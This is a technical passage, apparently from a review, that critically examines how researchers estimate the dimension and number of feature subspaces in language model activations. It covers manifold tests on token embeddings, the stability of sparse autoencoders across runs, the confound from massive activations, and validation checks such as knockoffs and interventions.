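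Vocabulary size has opposite effects on the estimate depending on whether neighbours are occurrences of the same word or of different words. When they are the same word, samples with fewer distinct words give higher estimates. Osman and colleagues suggest that this is because more occurrences of each word reveal more of its variation. Edge effects would produce the same pattern, because 128 neighbours make up a larger share of a small cluster than of a large one. When neighbours are different words, a larger vocabulary raises the estimate, which eventually levels off.

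This is good evidence against comparing estimates between data sets with different vocabularies, but it does not much weaken the main findings about layers and training. The peak in the middle layers appeared on both sides of the switch. Shuffling text preserves how often each token occurs, so vocabulary does not explain why Cheng and colleagues found a much lower peak in shuffled text. *Less is More* compares the same text before and after fine-tuning, which also holds the vocabulary fixed. Osman and colleagues did find a sharp second peak in the last layers, which they regard as an artefact and which appeared only in samples close to the switch.

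### Whether token embeddings form a manifold

All these methods assume that the data near a point look like a smooth surface with a definite dimension. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested this assumption on token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer.

Their test counts how many other tokens lie within distance $r$ of a given token and plots the logarithm of that count against $\log r$. On a manifold that does not bend too sharply, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the dimension, so a significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold. A weaker assumption, which they call a fibre bundle, allows the slope to fall as the radius grows, as it would on a thickened sheet that looks three-dimensional from close up and two-dimensional from further away. A significant increase in slope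 is evidence against both.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Median dimension, smaller radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

Some of the rejections may be due to chance. At the significance level of 0.001, without a correction for the number of tests, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B and 32 in the other two models. The smallest p-values, between $5\times10^{-9}$ and $3\times10^{-7}$, are stronger evidence than the number of rejections. Even multiplied by the number of tokens, they are 0.01 or less, so if the test is well calibrated, the assumption fails for at least one token in each model. Rejections of a fibre bundle are rarer, with 19 in GPT-2, three in Mistral-7B,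 one in Llemma-7B and none in Pythia-6.9B.

A rejection could indicate a sharp corner, a place where pieces of different dimension meet, or a smooth surface that bends more tightly than the test allows, and the test does not distinguish between these. Robinson and colleagues chose the largest permitted radius by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens, so the result depends partly on that choice.

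Most of the other studies also measure activations other than token embeddings. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, accepts the result for embeddings but proposes that later layers organise activations into a smooth manifold. The evidence includes intrinsic dimension estimates of 1% to 3% of the number of axes in six small models. These low estimates do not test the proposal, because the estimators return a number whether or not a manifold exists. A test would also have to limit the manifold's curvature, because a smooth curve that winds enough can pass through any finite set of points.

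Robinson and colleagues are more pessimistic about later layers. They prove that under certain conditions a generic transformer carries irregularities in the embeddings through to its output. One condition is that the embeddings lie in a manifold of low enough dimension, which they check with their own dimension estimates. Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B satisfy the conditions whether the estimates use the smaller or the larger radii, but GPT-2 and Llemma-7B satisfy them only with the larger radii. The result also might not apply to a trained model, which could differ from a generic one.

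A union of subspaces would also fail the manifold test, because a line and a plane that cross do not form a manifold at the crossing. When a ball centred on a point of the line near the plane grows large enough to reach the plane, the slope rises, which is also evidence against a fibre bundle. An earlier study, *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024), concluded that the embeddings form a stratified manifold, made of pieces with different dimensions. In GPT-2, the median dimension was 16 for tokens that contain a digit and 498 for all other tokens.

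A union of subspaces of different sizes should produce varying local dimension, but so can uneven density, tight curvature, or a sum model in which the number of active blocks varies. The variation is therefore weak evidence for such a union, though it is evidence against methods that give every subspace the same dimension. It also reveals little about how many subspaces there are, and the local values are not always reliable. Llemma-7B's median of 4,096 at the smaller radii equals its number of axes, which looks more like a ceiling than a measurement, and the same tokens have a median of 11 at the larger radii.

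## Whether there is one correct number of feature subspaces

Researchers disagree about whether there is one correct number of features. Some think a trained network has a definite set of them, which better methods will eventually find. Others think the number depends on how much error and detail one accepts. Most of the evidence comes from SAEs, so it bears more directly on single directions than on subspaces. A similar question arises when a dimension estimate changes greatly with the radius, since some of the estimates may be wrong or there may be no single correct one.

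### The case for a definite set

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the strongest argument for a definite set of features. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ fixed directions, with no negative coefficients, and that no small group of directions is close to linearly dependent. They also assume that every combination of $K$ features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. They prove that no other dictionary can then describe all the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ active directions. A dictionary with even one direction fewer than $M$ would need at least $2K$ active directions for some activation, or 128 if $K$ is 64, so no smaller dictionary can describe every activation almost as sparsely.

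Real SAEs are too small to hold every feature and fit only approximately. For these, Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary of size $m$, trained with the right number of active directions, recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of activations that contain the feature, the features are in order of frequency and $C$ is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak, however. If frequencies fall in proportion to $i^{-1.5}$, a dictionary 32 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about three times as many features, though many more were recovered in simulations.

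To test the theory, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs of size 4,096 had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. The best match for a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.09. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while PCA on different collections mostly gave no shared directions and never more than 15%.

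This is good evidence for a stable core of common features, at least in embedding models, but it doesn't determine $M$. Even the number of features the two models share depends on the matching rule. Their largest SAEs shared about 11,000 features when the activity of matched features had to correlate at 0.7 or above, and about 27,000 when the threshold was 0.5. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet the conditions for a unique answer.

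### The case that the number depends on resolution

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define a canonical set of features as one that is unique and complete, and whose features cannot be divided. They tested completeness and indivisibility, mainly with eight SAEs for GPT-2 that had between 768 and 98,304 directions.

To test completeness, they moved directions from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the direction carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. Directions whose best match in the smaller SAE had a cosine below 0.7 usually lowered the error. When the second-smallest SAE was compared with the smallest, 657 of its 1,536 directions fell below that threshold. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE had no similar direction. The error was still falling at the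 largest SAE size tested.

To test whether SAE directions are indivisible, researchers trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of one of the original SAEs. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 directions and used about four of them to reconstruct each original direction. It split a direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right original direction from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the original directions, so a large part of what distinguishes them does not come from shared parts.

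Leask and colleagues illustrate such combinations with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can have six directions, one for each colour and each shape, with two active at a time. It can also have nine directions, one for each combination such as "blue square", with one active at a time. The second dictionary is sparser, so a larger SAE tends to learn it.

Peng and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because the example breaks the theorem's assumptions. If blueness and squareness are each fully on or fully off, one direction reproduces every blue square exactly, and both dictionaries are correct. If their strengths vary independently, blue squares fill part of a plane, and one direction is not enough. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how freely real features vary and combine, which neither paper measures in a language model.

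Peng and colleagues attribute many combined directions to SAEs having too few active directions. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs all used between 35 and 44 active directions, regardless of SAE size. In the embedding models, a feature for words starting with "a" became harder to find as the SAE grew, then returned at the largest sizes. This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active directions as the largest. Some apparent changes of resolution may therefore result from poorly chosen settings.

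Even if the set is definite, the dimension of each subspace may not be. The theorem doesn't cover a feature that fills a plane, because the plane's two coordinates are nearly always active together. Any two independent directions in the plane describe it equally well. The linear dimension of a curve, such as the one the months form, is definite only once we choose how much error to permit.

### What changes between training runs

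If SAEs find a definite set of features, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values should find much the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia-160M with 32,768 directions per SAE. They paired the directions one to one and counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of the features matched. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 directions per SAE, 30% matched.

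Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of features found in a single SAE. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had clear interpretations, so they were not simply noise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up activation space, and that the resulting categories can be divided further.

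Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a partial reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, based on 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. They used a looser standard, counting a direction as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of directions reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing unstable directions did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. With ten billion training tokens, about 8% of directions were still unstable.

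They suggest that the unstable directions are often different bases for the same subspace. In a synthetic test, 20 of 100 features lay in one plane. SAEs from different runs recovered similar subspaces for this group, but the individual features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Bhalla and colleagues similarly argue that SAEs can cover a curved feature with many equally good sets of directions. On this view, SAEs can disagree on directions even if there is a definite set of subspaces.

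In GPT-2, however, the unstable directions together spread over roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 axes. This is too large a part of activation space to be a low-dimensional feature subspace, and the result does not show how that part divides into features.

Matching directions between runs can also hide differences. Suppose an SAE covers a plane with four directions spaced 90 degrees apart. If another run learns the same four directions rotated by any angle, each direction still has a counterpart within 45 degrees, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.707. Both runs would pass the 0.7 test, although neither set of directions is special.

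Using more active directions does not clearly bring SAEs closer to one answer either. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 80, the stable share fell from 62% to 50%. Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend. But neither group varied the number of active directions and the dictionary size together, as Peng and colleagues did.

### How curved features absorb directions

Even with a definite set of features, the size of an SAE's dictionary can be a very poor estimate of the number of features it has found. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model training as dividing an SAE's $N$ directions among features. Feature $i$ occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving a feature $n$ directions makes its loss proportional to $n^{-\beta}$.

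If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, extra directions keep improving the common features slightly, and the number of features found grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, increasing the number of directions tenfold increases the number of features found fivefold. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million directions used most of them on a single curved feature and found only about three million features.

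Whether this happens in practice depends on the features' shapes. SAEs trained on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions kept improving as directions were added, up to at least 10,000, with $\beta$ around 0.05. When the points' distance from the centre also varied, improvement stopped at about two directions per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider the second case more realistic, and it also fits the cone that Engels and colleagues found for the months.

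They leave the question open because neither exponent is known for real features. In one estimate, they put $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often the directions of two Gemma SAEs are active. But the measured frequencies fall as $i^{-0.57}$ to $i^{-0.74}$, which would make $\alpha$ negative under their formula. More usefully, they found few near-duplicate directions in the Gemma SAEs, which is some evidence against massive absorption.

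### One direction counted as dozens of features

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a case in which the subspace is clear but the count is still wrong. Massive activations are extremely large values that appear in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first. Because of them, the first principal component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten language models they studied. In several models, a 95% variance rule would therefore return a dimension of 1, whatever else the layer represents.

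An SAE could represent this component with one direction $v$. It can also use two directions that lean away from $v$ by the same angle $\theta$ on opposite sides:

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u, \qquad v = \frac{d_+ + d_-}{2\cos\theta}.$$

Here $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$, so there are infinitely many exact solutions. Limiting only the number of active directions does not steer an SAE toward the simplest solution. The SAEs used 38 to 106 such directions per model, and almost none reappeared in other runs.

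These directions also look extremely important, because the sideways parts of $d_+$ and $d_-$ normally cancel, and removing one direction leaves the other's sideways part behind. At an angle of 80 degrees, removing one direction causes about eight times as much squared error as removing both. In five of the models, only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important directions reappeared in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of all directions.

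Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component before training and added it back afterwards. The share of the top 50 directions that reappeared rose to at least 73% in every affected model, but the share across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%. Massive activations therefore explain the instability of the most important directions, but not most of the instability elsewhere.

They also compared subspaces across runs. From each SAE they took the group of directions most aligned with the first component, using a cut-off of five times the median alignment, and computed the squared affinity between the spans of these groups. The table includes the value expected for random subspaces of the same dimensions.

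| Model | Dimension of the span | Squared affinity across runs | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 455 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 713 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 935 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 114 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 141 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

GPT-2 has the highest agreement in the table, but most of it would arise by chance, because two subspaces that each fill over half the space must overlap. Qwen's agreement is lower, but it is nine times what chance would give. For every model, subspaces from different runs agree more than random subspaces would, but far from perfectly. Each subspace's dimension is just the number of directions that passed the cut-off, so it does not estimate anything in the model.

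I don't expect any of these methods to give a single total for a language model. The common features may well form a definite set, but rare ones keep appearing as dictionaries and samples grow, and no method can count a feature that never occurs in the sample. It is more realistic to ask how many subspaces of a given strength and frequency a method can find reliably.

### Null data with the same covariance

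No one knows the true count for a language model, but researchers can still check whether an estimate responds to the right things. One check is to run the same method on artificial data that have no feature subspaces. To match the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations, one draws

$$\tilde x = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2} g,$$

where $g$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. If the method returns about the same count for these data, the count reflects the covariance alone.

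This could help interpret the nine subspaces that Huang and Hahn's method often found in GPT-2. In the Gaussian data, principal components are independent, so with the right rotation all 24 starting subspaces should remain separate. If the method still found nine in this data, we would learn little about GPT-2 from that number.

The test cannot check a dimension found by PCA, because the two data sets have the same principal components by design. It can also reject the null simply because massive activations put enormous values on a few tokens, while the Gaussian data spread the same variance over all of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token lowers the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, so it makes sense to leave that token out before running the test.

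Ansuini and colleagues compared an image classifier's activations with Gaussian data of the same covariance and showed that covariance did not explain their dimension estimates. Gerasimov and colleagues instead compared a trained GPT-2 with one that had random weights. Far fewer SAE directions were stable in the random model, although many still scored well for interpretability. The two models' activations also differ in covariance, so this control cannot separate the effect of covariance from that of other learned structure.

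### Agreement across seeds and samples

Repeating an estimate with new seeds and samples shows how much of it is due to chance. Two runs can find the same number of subspaces without finding the same ones, so for a count, one should also match the subspaces across runs and compare their affinity with a random baseline.

Estimates can agree and still be wrong. A training schedule can produce the same wrong count every time, and a strong penalty can also force agreement. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan raised the share of directions that reappeared across SAEs from about 63% to 93% by penalising large coefficients. The SAEs agreed more because they represented less of the activations, with the variance left unexplained outside the first component rising from 23% to 54%.

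Samples from different sources test whether the features belong to the network or to a particular collection of text. Peng and colleagues ran this kind of test by comparing text collections, but they studied directions rather than subspaces.

### Planted subspaces

Another check is to measure a method's sensitivity by adding artificial features of known dimension to real activations and seeing whether the method finds them. For white noise, the detection threshold can be calculated from theory. If a circle of radius $r$ is present in 1% of 10,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates, PCA on the pooled data can detect its plane only when $r$ is more than about 18% of the typical length of the noise. There is no such formula for real activations, so one would have to vary the radius, frequency and dimension of the added features and record when the method fails.

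The recovery rate for planted subspaces can be used to estimate the number of natural ones only if natural features resemble the planted ones in strength, dimension and how they occur together. If a method recovers 60 of 100 planted planes and reports 300 other subspaces, dividing 300 by the 60% recovery rate gives an estimate of 500 natural subspaces. The method could also have split or invented some of the 300.

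Bhalla and colleagues planted curved features in fully synthetic data with 128 coordinates. An SAE with 512 directions recovered them best when about four directions were active at a time. Such tests are useful for choosing settings, but they lack the background of other features that makes real activations difficult to analyze.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are a statistical method for limiting false discoveries. For each variable, one creates a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other variables but no additional information about the outcome. A real variable counts as a discovery only if it predicts the outcome clearly better than its copy. Let $W_j$ be the importance of variable $j$ minus that of its copy. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below $q$, one selects variables with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

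$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

A useless variable is as likely to appear less important than its copy as more important, so counting the large negative scores gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to chance.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to an SAE for Pythia-70M, with the outcome being whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Of the 512 most active directions, 129 passed with $q = 0.1$, so we would expect about 13 of them to be false if the method's assumptions held. But Enkhbayar generated the copies from a Gaussian model, while SAE coefficients are often zero and never negative, so the guarantee is only approximate.

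The paper goes too far in describing the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, because a direction for French grammar could be a real feature and still be irrelevant to film reviews. The 129 directions also can't be counted as 129 subspaces, because several directions may share a subspace. In that case, each may add nothing once the others are known, and the method could reject them all. Testing whole blocks would be closer to the present problem, but it would only check blocks that another method had already proposed, and would not determine their dimensions or the total number.

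### Interventions on the model

Changing an activation inside a proposed subspace shows whether the model uses the information there. It can also help estimate the subspace's dimension. One can add directions until replacing the activation's component in the subspace has its full effect, then remove any directions that make no difference. Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on line breaks and Huang and Hahn's on GPT-2 showed that models use particular subspaces. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B gradually from one value of a concept to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's predictions changed smoothly.

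These experiments cannot determine the number of feature subspaces, because a subspace that contains two features will pass them, and half of a feature that the method has split may pass too. A smooth response also doesn't establish that the model normally uses the points in between.

The choice of intervention also matters. When Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's directions by the damage from setting each to zero, only 5.5% of the top 50 reappeared in another run. When they instead replaced each active coefficient with another value that the same direction takes when active, 83% did. Setting a coefficient to zero can create an activation that does not normally occur in the model, so a large effect may come from disrupting the cancellation between directions rather than from removing information.
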